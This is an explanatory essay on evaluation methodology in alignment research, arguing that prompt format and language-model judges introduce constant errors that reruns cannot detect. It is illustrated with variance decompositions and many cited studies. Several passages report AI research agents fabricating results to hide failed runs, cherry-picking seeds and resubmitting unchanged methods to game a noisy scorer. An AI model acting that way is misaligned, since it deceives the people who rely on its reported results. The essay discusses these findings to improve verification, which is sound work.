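# Prompt Format and Language-Model Judges as Sources of Error That Reruns Cannot Detect

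## What a rerun repeats and what it leaves fixed

AI alignment research studies whether AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to train systems that do. Much of it is experimental. Researchers put a set of questions to a language model, a program that answers text with text, and score its replies for a property such as honesty. They place each question inside a prompt template, a fixed block of wording and layout, and often use a second language model, the judge, to grade the replies. The template and the judge are easy to overlook, but either can change the score while the property under study stays the same.

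A rerun repeats an evaluation with the same code, questions, template and judge. It may use the old random seeds (the starting numbers that determine a program's random choices) or new ones. Either way, it reintroduces any error that the template or the judge introduced the first time.

### One experiment, part by part

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new training method reduces sycophancy, which *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes as "caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding the truth". In that study, AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ran this kind of experiment themselves, proposing training methods, applying them to the small open model Qwen3.5-2B and getting scores back from a separate evaluation program. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another automated agent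 that reduced sycophancy through further training. This example is simpler than either study, and its numbers are invented.

The team wants to measure the behaviour of two *target models*, the original model and a copy that has gone through the new training. It needs *items*, say 500 factual questions, each with a wrong answer that a user claims to believe. In one item, the user is fairly sure that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The *prompt template* supplies everything around the item: a sentence that introduces the user's opinion, two options labelled (A) and (B), and an instruction to reply with one letter. The template's *prompt format* consists of the features that should not affect its meaning, such as the option labels, the spacing and the position of that instruction.

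*Sampling settings* control how the model picks its words. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely next piece of text, while at higher temperatures it picks at random among likely ones.

The reply must then become a number. If the model answers with a letter, a few lines of code can extract it. If it answers in free text, a judge reads the reply together with a judge prompt, the instructions for grading, and decides whether the model caved. Chen and colleagues used both kinds of scoring, depending on the test, and also graded whole conversations. Last comes the *aggregate score*. Say the original model holds to the truth on 300 of the 500 items and the trained copy on 375. The team can report a gain of 15 percentage points, or it can report the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, as Chen and colleagues do:

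closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline) = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

They combine the scores from several tests using the geometric mean (for three tests, the cube root of the product), so a method that scores at baseline on even one test gets zero overall.

### What can go wrong with the number

Sycophancy is a *construct* rather than one of these parts. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a property that nobody can measure directly in the way one measures a person's height. The 375 correct replies are evidence about sycophancy, but several kinds of error can make that evidence misleading.

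*Random error* varies by chance between repetitions and shrinks as the team averages more of them. If the trained model's true rate is 75%, its score on a fresh draw of 500 comparable questions will typically be within about two points of that. *Systematic error* shifts every repetition in the same direction. For example, extraction code that recognises "(B)" but not "B." makes the same mistake each time it runs. Whether an error is random depends on what each repetition draws afresh. Confusing wording in a few questions causes random error if each repetition draws new questions, but systematic error if every repetition reuses the same 500.

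A *confound* is a feature that varies together with the one under study, so that the result cannot be attributed to either alone. Suppose the new training data also use lettered options and end with the same instruction as the test. The trained copy has then been trained on both resisting users and this layout, and the original model on neither. An *artifact* is a result that comes from the measuring procedure rather than the construct. If training has made the model reply in full sentences, and the extraction code counts every reply it cannot parse as "did not cave", the score goes up even though the model caves as often as before.

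In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) define *reliability* as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and *validity* as agreement when the methods are as different as possible. The sycophancy test is reliable if a second run gives 74% or 76%. A similar improvement in long conversations where a user keeps pushing back would be evidence that the test is valid.

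They insist on different methods because every test score mixes the trait with the method. In data on schoolchildren from 1934, which they reprint, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with classmates' ratings of honesty, but only at 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The word-association test had a reliability of only 0.28, compared with 0.82 for the ratings. That noise lowers the second correlation, but the standard correction for it raises the figure only to about 0.27. Much of what the ratings captured therefore came from the rating method.

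Validity also requires that a test's results not depend on things the test isn't meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which applies these ideas to language-model benchmarks, says a test's results should correlate with those of tests for similar phenomena, and only with those. The example experiment has a flaw of this kind because the user is wrong in all 500 items. A model that always contradicted the user would get a perfect score on every rerun. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, calls reliability necessary but insufficient.

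### A ladder of repetitions

The team, or someone who doubts it, can repeat the experiment in at least six ways.

| Repetition | What changes | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Same code, same seeds | Only the machine and the person running it | Invented or miscopied numbers, missing files |
| New seeds | The random draws in training and in sampling | A lucky draw |
| New items | The questions, chosen by the same procedure | A result that holds only for the first 500 questions |
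| New template | The wording and layout around each item | An effect of prompt format |
| New judge | The model that grades, or its instructions | An effect of the grader |
| Different method | The whole way of measuring the construct | A result tied to this kind of test |

Only the first two rows are reruns. The rows are not strictly cumulative, because a team that has stored the models' replies can have a new judge grade them without changing the items or the template. Changing the template requires querying the models again, which can be worthwhile because layout alone sometimes changes a score by many points.

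Several papers use terms that divide this ladder in roughly the same place. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) defines computational reproducibility as getting the same results from the same data and procedures, which is the first row. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates results reproducibility, where the numbers stay statistically similar under new seeds or a new implementation, from inferential reproducibility, where the conclusion holds when the set-up changes. Ulurmak and Kurban treat rerunning the same prompt template as a test of whether the computation repeats, and changing the wording or the order of answers as a test of whether the measurement is robust.

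### Direct and conceptual replication

*Statistical Significance in Psychological Research* (Lykken, 1968) distinguishes three kinds of replication by how much of the original study they repeat. A literal replication duplicates everything, and its closest approximation is for the original investigator to run more subjects. An operational replication follows the procedure in the published methods section, which shows whether that procedure works for other investigators. In a constructive replication, the second investigator gets only the claimed fact and devises new methods of sampling, measurement and analysis. According to Lykken, this also tests the validity of the original methods.

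Lykken's example of a useful operational replication is Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to add numbers but depended on seeing its trainer. The written recipe did not mention the trainer, so the investigators who followed it left the trainer out, and the effect vanished. Published code contains every detail of the procedure, including the ones its author never thought about, so a rerun is closer to Lykken's literal replication. This is a disadvantage here because the rerun also repeats any overlooked detail that produced the result, as the trainer's presence did for Hans.

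Later writers reduced the three kinds to two. In the 2009 definition by Schmidt that *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) quotes, a direct replication repeats an experimental procedure and can produce facts, whereas a conceptual replication may produce understanding. (Usage in machine learning differs. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) applies "direct" to repetitions that deliberately modify the implementation.)

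*On the scientific superiority of conceptual replications for scientific progress* (Crandall and Sherman, 2016) describes cases where direct replication repeated an error for years. In 1961 James Stoner found that people made riskier choices after discussing a set of written scenarios in a group. Dozens of psychologists spent a decade studying this "risky shift", many of them using Stoner's own scenarios, which happened to favour risk. When other scenarios led a group to lean towards caution at the start, discussion made it more cautious. Discussion generally makes groups more extreme in whichever direction they already lean, which nobody could have learned by reusing the original scenarios.

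Earp and Trafimow (2015) make a good opposing argument in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*. They want direct replication first because a failed conceptual replication is ambiguous, since defenders of the original finding can always blame the new method. They also argue that it makes little sense to test a theory before knowing that the effect it explains is real.

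The two positions conflict less for experiments on language models than they do in psychology. Taking a test changes a person, but a model with fixed weights and no memory between sessions can answer the same 500 items under two templates, with everything else held constant. A different result then points to the template as the cause. The middle rows of the ladder cover repetitions of this kind, which change one known part of the original procedure.

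### The case for reruns when AI does the research

AI agents can now propose a study, run it and write it up, and their readers need some way to decide what to believe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, such as judging what an experiment implies. It argues that training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. A well-written report is therefore weak evidence that its claims are true. Checking whether an experiment gives the same number again is a crisp task, and a rerun does this without requiring anyone to trust the honesty or competence of the system that reported the number. Computing experiments are also unusually well suited to reruns because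 their essential materials are code and data, although *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) points out that the code is often unavailable.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much a reader misses by looking only at the write-up. For the study, three AI agents wrote 117 computer science papers. An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave those by Anthropic's Claude Code an average of 5.45 out of 10, against 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers with access to the code and logs scored them 0.85 points lower, though access may not account for the whole difference because these were different reviewers.

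In Chen and colleagues' study, a single training run took about half an hour on one processor, but the agents produced far more methods than people could inspect by rerunning them.

### What a rerun catches

Fabricated results are the clearest case. According to *MLR-Bench* (2025), coding agents covered up failed runs with fabricated results even when explicitly told not to. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared their 117 papers with the agents' own output files, they found mismatched results in 5% of the papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31% of those by Claude Code and 77% of those by Kimi Code. If someone else runs the program, it will not produce a fabricated number except by coincidence.

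More often, the reported number appears in the agent's files but comes from a different experiment, metric or run. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 AI-written submissions by hand, and about four in five of the claims without proper support had this error. A check that searched the files for the reported value accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers. Running the experiment that the submission names and comparing the output with the reported number should expose most of them.

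Rerunning code exposes some coding mistakes but not others. Missing scripts, undocumented settings and changed software versions tend to show up as soon as someone else tries to run the code. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) reports that people reproducing economics and political science papers found more serious coding errors in 25% of them. Some such errors stop the program or change its output on another machine, but others can be found only by reading the code. For example, *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) notes that generated code can run without an error message while implementing the wrong algorithm.

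Detecting a result that depends on lucky seeds takes a rerun with new seeds, the second row of the ladder, because the same seeds reproduce the same luck. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, list cherry-picking random seeds among the ways their research agents raised their scores without doing the intended work. Some of Chen and colleagues' agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that the noisy scorer would give it a higher score. Luck can also inflate a result without any bad intent. Chen and colleagues report the best of roughly 150 scored methods for each alignment failure, and they say that taking the maximum of noisy scores biases the figure upwards. If 150 methods were all equally good and each score carried a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the top score would on average be about five points above the true value. A rerun of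 the winner with new seeds would on average score about five points lower.

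## How a constant error passes every rerun

Rerunning an evaluation with new seeds can show that a score was lucky, but it can't reveal the influence of the prompt template or the judge, because both stay the same in every run.

1. A score depends on the template and the judge as well as on the model, and the same template or judge can move one model's score more than another's.
2. A rerun keeps the template and the judge, so whatever they added to the first score they add again.
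3. Averaging over repetitions removes only what varies between them.
4. The average of many reruns therefore settles on the true value plus the added error, and the error bars shrink around that wrong number.

If this argument is right, a successful rerun is evidence that the original result was not luck, but it can't distinguish a real effect from an artifact of the same size, since both would produce the same result. Steps 3 and 4 are arithmetic, so a critic has to dispute step 1 or step 2, by arguing that the error cancels when researchers compare two models or that judges are too inconsistent to repeat it.

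### The score as a sum

The score of one model on one item, with one template, one judge and one run, can be written as

score = average + M + I + T + J + MI + MT + MJ + other interactions + noise

The single letters are *main effects*. M is how far the model's true tendency lies from the average of all models, and I is how far the item's lies from the average of all items. T is how much the template raises or lowers every model's score, and J is how lenient the judge is towards every model. The pairs of letters are *interactions*. MT, for example, is the template's effect on this model's score beyond its effect on all models.

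| Part | Example in the sycophancy test | Shrinks with more |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The model answers the same question differently on another run | Runs, and also items, templates and judges |
| MI | One model happens to know the facts behind some of the questions | Items |
| MT | Lettered options make one model cave less and leave another unchanged | Templates |
| MJ | The judge counts one model's polite style as caving | Judges |
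| T and J | The template or the judge lowers every model's score equally | Templates (T) or judges (J) |

Suppose all models face the same items, templates and judges. The error in one model's standing relative to the others then has the variance

σ²(MI)/items + σ²(MT)/templates + σ²(MJ)/judges + σ²(noise)/(items × templates × judges × runs)

where σ² is the variance of each part and the words stand for how many of each the team uses. (Interactions between three factors are left out here. They shrink in the same manner.) The number of runs appears only under the noise. With one template and one judge, unlimited runs on unlimited items still leave σ²(MT) + σ²(MJ).

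In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) works through the version with items and judges and draws the same conclusion about benchmarks graded by a language model. Adding items, the usual response to a noisy benchmark, does not reduce the interaction between system and judge.

This way of splitting up a score comes from *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on psychological and educational measurement. The theory treats any measurement as one draw from all the measurements a researcher could have taken. The conditions that could have differed, such as the items or the judge, are called *facets*. A first study varies the facets and estimates how much each contributes to the differences between scores. A *decision study* then uses those estimates in a formula like the one above to predict how much adding items or judges would reduce the error.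 The usual summary is the generalizability coefficient, σ²(M) divided by the sum of σ²(M) and the error variance. It equals 1 when differences between scores reflect only differences between models, and researchers conventionally want at least 0.8.

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark described a related problem in experiments on language. Researchers would test a small set of words on many people and then draw conclusions about the language in general. Testing more people makes such a result more certain only for those words. The same problem arises when a team tests a model with one template and states its conclusion about the model in general.

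The team could limit its claim to the model under that one template, and MT would then be part of what it is measuring. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice matters. It studied AI agents, which consist of a model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. Calculated from the same scores on nine benchmarks, the coefficient was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking fixed pairs of model and scaffold, and between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the underlying models.

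### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two models each cave to a mistaken user 30% of the time. The template ends with an instruction that happens to make the second model firmer, so that its measured rate is 22%, while the first model's stays at 30%. A team tests each model on 1,000 items. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.30 × 0.70/1,000 + 0.22 × 0.78/1,000) ≈ 0.0195

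or about two percentage points, so the gap of eight points is 4.1 standard errors wide. Chance alone would produce one that large less than once in 20,000 experiments.

A second team reruns the test with 1,000 fresh items per model and has a 98% chance of finding a statistically significant gap in the same direction. The chance would be the same if the second model really did cave eight points less often. The rerun therefore should not change a reader's odds that the gap reflects a real difference rather than a template effect.

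Adding ten fresh sets of 1,000 items makes the false gap look more certain. The true gap is zero, but in the pooled results the measured gap is about 13 standard errors from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.8 to 9.2 points.

Now suppose the team varies the template, and that over all the templates it could reasonably have written, the effect on the gap averages zero with a standard deviation of 8 points. The typical error from a single template is then 8 points. With five templates it falls to 8/√5, or 3.6 points, and with ten it falls to 2.5. Sampling error adds to this. If the team splits 1,000 items per model among five templates, the total error is about 4.1 points, roughly half the 8.0 points it would get from 10,000 items per model under a single template.

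The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the effects average zero. If every template uses lettered options, and lettered options make the second model firmer, all ten templates will give the same wrong answer.

### When the error cancels in a comparison

Most alignment experiments compare models, and a constant error need not distort a comparison. Hardy et al. and Anand both derive that the main effects of template and judge, T and J, cancel when the models share the same templates and judges. If the template in the example had lowered both models to 22%, the gap between them would have been zero.

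The error left the first model's score unchanged and lowered the second's by eight points. Its main effect is the average of the two, minus four points, which cancels when the models are compared. The remaining interaction, plus four for the first model and minus four for the second, accounts for the whole eight-point gap. The error therefore cancels only if it is equal for both models, and researchers have to measure it to check that.

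In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered each of the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, ten times. The same five models then judged every answer on a scale from 1 to 10. Gemini 3 Flash beat Llama 3.3 70B by 1.42 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, and by 0.15 when the judge was the much weaker Qwen 2.5 7B. Neither judge was grading its own answers, and the two gaps would have been the same if the judges had differed only in being lenient or strict by a fixed amount.

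Repetition did not remove the effect on rankings. When Zhu and colleagues picked one judge at random to do all the grading, the top model differed from the full panel's choice in about half of their trials. That rate stayed between 49% and 51% as the number of graded answers per question rose from 5 to 50. On their other benchmark, MindEval, which simulates mental health support, four of the five judges agreed on the complete ranking. The top model there differed from the panel's choice in about 20% of trials, and repetition did not lower that rate either.

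If the training data share the test's layout, as in the earlier example of a confound, the template may affect a further-trained copy of a model differently from the original. The template's effect may then not cancel when the two are compared, even though they have so much in common that cancellation seems most likely there.

Cancellation also doesn't help with claims about a level, such as that a model caves less than a quarter of the time, because T and J remain in the score in full. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark where they estimated both.

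### When the judge is noisy

Language models used as judges contradict themselves, and reruns reveal this noise. Reruns don't reveal the constant part of a judge's error, which is separate from the noise and can be large even when the noise is small. For example, if a judge consistently counts every polite disagreement as caving, its grades will agree almost perfectly from run to run.

Noise in single grades can become a constant error in the total. In another invented case, the judge has a 10% chance of grading each reply wrongly, whatever the correct grade is. A model that caves 30% of the time will then score 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 34%. Grading the same replies again would change about 18% of the verdicts, which anyone comparing individual grades would notice, but the total would still be near 34%. The same errors also shrink a true gap of ten points between two models to eight.

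In practice, scores may vary too little between runs to alert anyone. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much each model's MT-Bench score would vary with the choice of judge and with residual noise, given one graded answer per question. The choice of judge contributed 36 to 53 times as much variance as the noise. Sometimes the noise disappears because replies are being reused. Anand had each judge repeat its grading three times, and found that the service carrying the requests was storing the first replies and sending them back. In 99.8% of cases, the repeat grade was a byte-for-byte copy. Anyone relying on those repeats would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

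To check for false alarms, Anand also compared two sets of answers from the same system, so the true difference was zero. The usual protocol reported a difference in only 2.5% of the pairs. This suggests that noise rarely causes false alarms, but it has no bearing on those caused by interactions, because a judge that is harsh towards a particular system is equally harsh towards both sets of that system's answers.

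### How large the terms are

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 have estimated the parts of this sum. Their percentages are not directly comparable because each depends on the models, items, templates and judges included.

**Runs.** Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models solve 99 programming problems five times under each of two prompts. Automatic tests decided whether a solution passed, so there was no judge. If the question is how a model would do on new problems of this kind, unlimited repetition narrows the confidence interval by at most

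1 − 1/√(1 + w/b)

where w is the variance between runs on the same problem and b is the variance between problems. The median value of w/b was 0.34, which gives 14%. The figure for the most variable model was 23%. Repetition buys so little because the models passed or failed about 80% of the problems on all five attempts. They ran at a temperature of 0.3, and a higher setting would leave more noise for repetition to remove.

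*ReasonBENCH* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Differences between repeats accounted for 1.2% of the variance in a comparison of reasoning strategies and 0.6% in a comparison of models. However, about a quarter of the variance in each comparison remained unexplained, and this would include run-to-run noise on individual items.

Anand's main experiment covered 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) and nine judges, who scored answers from 0 to 5. On questions from MT-Bench, the coefficient for a single judge never rises above 0.60, however many items are added. This ceiling means that σ²(MJ) is two thirds as large as the variance between the systems. Three of the nine judges were included to widen the range: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate. Without them, the ceiling rises to just under 0.80 on MT-Bench and exceeds 0.80 on the other three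 sets of questions. With 30 items, reaching 0.8 on MT-Bench takes 25 judges if they are drawn from a group like the full nine, or five if they are drawn from a group like the other six.

The ceiling is also much less of a problem when a judge chooses between two answers instead of scoring one at a time. Anand puts it at 0.986 in a smaller test of this kind, with 11 systems and four judges. But pairwise judging introduces position bias, which averaged 8.6 percentage points and varied by system, so it would not cancel in a comparison unless the team balanced the order of the answers.

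Hardy and colleagues report a similar limit for agents. Adding infinitely many tasks would raise the coefficient for ranking models by at most about 0.10, and on one web-browsing benchmark it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

In Zhu and colleagues' data, the choice of judge accounts for more than 94% of the variance in a model's MT-Bench score when one judge grades one answer per question. For GPT-5.2, going from one answer per question to ten would cut the total variance by about 2%. Their remedy, CyclicJudge, rotates the answers among a panel of five judges so that each grades an equal share and their average offsets cancel. This requires no more gradings than using a single judge. At five graded answers per question, it reduced the rate at which the top model differed from the panel's choice from 51%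 to 20%. Any error that all five judges share remains, because the panel's average is the standard of comparison.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges rate 141 replies by four models to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Each judge rated every reply under five wordings of the instructions, with eight repeats. Differences in the judges' general strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall safety rating, and their disagreements over particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. Repeats accounted for less than 0.5%, as did the average effect of wording. The interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%, which means a rewording could make one judge stricter and another more lenient. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found the same pattern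 in a multilingual study, where the way of prompting the judge explained 1.2% of the variance by itself and 5.6% in interaction with the judge. Messing does not estimate interactions between the judge and the model under test, so the AILuminate figures are more informative about absolute safety ratings than about comparisons between models.

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three small open models on alignment benchmarks while varying the template, sampling settings, number of worked examples in the prompt and scoring method. On the four benchmarks with free-text answers, interactions accounted for 41–54% of the variance in scores, and the identity of the model accounted for 2–25%. One check closely resembles the invented example. In each of four configurations of TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, the models ranked in the same order on three different subsamples of the questions,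 apart from one tie, but that order was not the same in all four configurations.

The largest interaction comes from a study of AI preferences. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or loss of memory, using five methods of eliciting a preference. The combination of model, outcome and method accounted for 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model from another. Only the remaining 12.4% would persist if the method changed, and Hung estimates that reaching a coefficient of 0.8 would take about 38 methods. These methods differ far more than templates usually do, since some elicit a choice and others a threshold or a rate of exchange. The main analysis also covers only five models, and so few can leave a coefficient very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) crossed five models with four scaffolds and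 four benchmarks, and its coefficient of 0.25 had a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88.

Leaving these terms out makes published confidence intervals too narrow, and the problem grows with the sample size. Messing simulated this with judgments of 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt did reasonably well on samples of 100 pairs. On samples of 2,000, they narrowed around the result for that one judge and prompt, and contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

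Messing also reanalysed the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents at the command line, whose error bars reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. With those error bars, 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models can be told apart, but none can once the intervals also allow for other tasks and scaffolds.

The prompt template is not always a large source of variance. Messing compared four prompt wordings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and all prompt-related effects together accounted for 2.7% of the variance. Messing had excluded a fifth wording, which lacked the instruction to answer with a letter and led to many replies being cut off before they gave an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

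## Small changes in prompt format and large changes in test scores

Prompt-format sensitivity is how much a model's score changes when the prompt's layout changes but its meaning does not. Researchers often choose layout details without much thought, such as whether a colon or a dash follows the word "Question", whether that word is in capitals, and whether the answer options have letters or numerals. Most measurements of this sensitivity come from tests of ability. Their questions have correct answers, so a change in score cannot be explained as a difference of opinion invited by the new layout.

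Other changes can look like format effects in the results. A paraphrase changes the wording of the question or instruction. Many prompts include a few worked examples, and swapping them gives the model different information about the task. Random sampling can change an answer even when the prompt stays the same.

In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open models at temperature zero, changing one kind of prompt feature at a time to separate the effects of layout and wording. For each question, they recorded the share of prompt variants that produced the model's most common answer. On questions with a correct answer, this share averaged 0.94 for paraphrases, 0.87 for changes to separators, spacing and letter case, and 0.83 for new option labels, so layout affected the answers more than rewording did.

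Temperature zero does not remove all randomness. *RCCM* (2026) reports collecting 960 answers a second time under the original settings, with the same seed and a temperature of zero. Only 230 matched the originals word for word, and 78 changed from right to wrong or the reverse. These reversals partly cancel in an average, so evidence for a format effect has to come from totals over many questions rather than single answers.

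### A colon, a space, a capital letter

The best-known study of the subject is *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). The table shows three of its examples. Braces mark where each item's text goes, and a slash marks a line break.

| Change | Lower-scoring format | Higher-scoring format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colons removed | `passage:{} / answer:{}` | `passage {} / answer {}` | 4% and 83% |
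| Spaces added | `Passage::{} Answer::{}` | `Passage:: {} Answer:: {}` | 8% and 64% |
| Capitals removed | `COMMENT: {} ANSWER: {}` | `comment: {} answer: {}` | 61% and 71% |

In the first example, the model has to sort short passages into four types of stereotype. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the format with colons pushed the model towards wrong answers rather than just confusing it.

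These figures come from *probability ranking*, in which a program picks the valid answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Sclar and colleagues also scored some tasks by checking whether the model's written reply began with the right answer. Under this second method, the format with colons scored 61% and the one without scored 33%.

### How Sclar and colleagues measured the spread

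Extreme examples don't show how large the effect usually is. To measure that, the researchers needed a definition of "same meaning" that a program could apply, and they wrote a small grammar for it. The basic unit is a field, such as "Passage: " followed by the passage itself:

field = f(d) s ⟨text⟩

Here d is a descriptor such as "passage", f sets its letter case, and s is the separator between the descriptor and the text. A format joins several fields with a connecting string c, which may be a comma, a line break or a double bar. Lists of options can also differ in their numbering (letters, digits or Roman numerals) and in the wrapper around each number, as in "(A)" or "[A]".

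Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors. They can differ in f, s, c and numbering style, but the grammar never replaces a word with a synonym. Extra rules exclude layouts that nobody would write, such as a line break inside each field but none between fields. The worked examples and their order stayed the same, and the instruction changed only where it had to name the new option labels.

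The *spread* of a model on a task is then

spread = highest accuracy over the formats − lowest accuracy over the formats

The team took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large public collection, and drew ten formats at random for each. The models included Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and two versions of Falcon-7B. Across models and numbers of worked examples, the median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every Llama 2 setting, and the largest spread was 76 points, on the 13-billion-parameter version. The spread persisted with larger models, instruction tuning and additional worked examples.

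Ten formats are a small sample of those the grammar allows, but testing hundreds on every item takes a lot of computation. The team's tool, FormatSpread, therefore uses *Thompson sampling*, a method for finding the best of many options when each trial gives only noisy information. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the format's true accuracy. After S correct answers in N trials, this distribution is Beta(α + S, β + N − S), where α and β represent the initial guess. In each round, the program draws one random value from every distribution, picks the format with the highest draw, tests it on a small batch of new items and updates its distribution. Formats that do badly soon stop being picked. Half of the evaluations go to finding the best format, and the other half to finding the worst.

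With 320 formats and a budget of 51,200 answers, this method came within one point of the true spread. Dividing the same budget equally among the formats gave an estimate that was off by four points. The wider search also found larger spreads. On Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the median spread was 17.1 points and the maximum was 87.6. On GPT-3.5, OpenAI's commercial model at the time, the median was 6.4 and the maximum was 56.2.

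The spread is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so adding more formats can never reduce it. Spreads from studies that tested different numbers of formats are therefore not directly comparable. Using the two most extreme scores also means that noise inflates the spread. If ten formats were equally good, and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the expected spread would be about three points.

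### Opposite results, both significant

The 7.5-point spread matters for comparisons because a change of format doesn't affect every model's score equally. Sclar and colleagues measured how often such a change reversed the result between two models. When one of the two larger Llama 2 models (13 and 70 billion parameters) beat the other by at least two points under one format, the probability that the loser would win by at least two points under another equivalent format was 0.141. For the smallest Llama 2 and Falcon-7B, it was 0.140.

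In 76% of the reversals between the larger pair, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 items, the first in favour of one model and the second in favour of the other, so a bigger sample would not have settled them. For the smaller pair, the figure was 47%. Multiplying 0.141 by 0.76 gives about 0.11. So when one of the larger models led by two points or more, there was roughly one chance in nine that switching to another equivalent format would produce a significant result the other way.

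Such reversals come from the interaction between model and template (MT). Two teams using different templates could publish opposite conclusions about the same two models, and each team's reruns would support its own conclusion.

A standard template would stop the teams from contradicting each other, but it would not show which team was right. When one format beat another on one model, it also did so on a second model only 56–61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Hardly any format is good for models in general, so any standard is likely to favour some models over others.

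### Newer models

The models in that study are now several years old. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kinds of format change to more recent ones. On ten tasks, the average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Some of GPT-4.1's 3.2 points may be noise. But on single tasks, the two large models had spreads of up to 8–10 points. Taking a vote among the answers from several formats reduced the average spread to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3.

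Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, found much larger effects by changing only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters on the knowledge test MMLU. The scores of four open models each varied by 16 to 29 points depending on the character, and the researchers could make any of the models they ranked come first by choosing the character. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" between the examples and 33% with "?".

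These results partly reflect unusual separators. Few researchers would separate examples with a question mark, and GPT-4o averaged 69% over all 30 characters, so its worst score was an outlier. The effect also depends on the test. The same four open models had spreads of only 2 to 10 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. But ordinary characters also produced low scores. Llama 3.1 8B had its lowest MMLU score with "&", and Qwen 2.5 7B had its lowest with "#". Qwen's average rose by 14 points when the prompt stated which character separated the examples, which suggests that the model had trouble identifying the boundaries between them.

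*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful figures for commercial models from late 2025. It tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. One group of changes, called prompt padding, adds spaces, quotation marks or line breaks to the beginning and end of the prompt. The worst of these lowered scores by an average of 1.9 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.8 for GPT-5, 5.4 for Qwen3-32B and 21.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. Typing errors and similar changes, which affect the wording rather than the format, lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 more, by 6.5 and 9.3 points.

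Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change of any kind altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores, and they ran each test only once, so some swaps could be sampling noise. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks changed the ranking most.

On tests of ability, changing a prompt's layout now typically shifts the strongest models' scores by a few points and small open models' scores by many more. Both effects are a problem for alignment research, because many of its experiments use small open models, such as the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model in Chen and colleagues' study, and the differences of interest are often only a few points.

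### Is the fault in the model or in the scoring?

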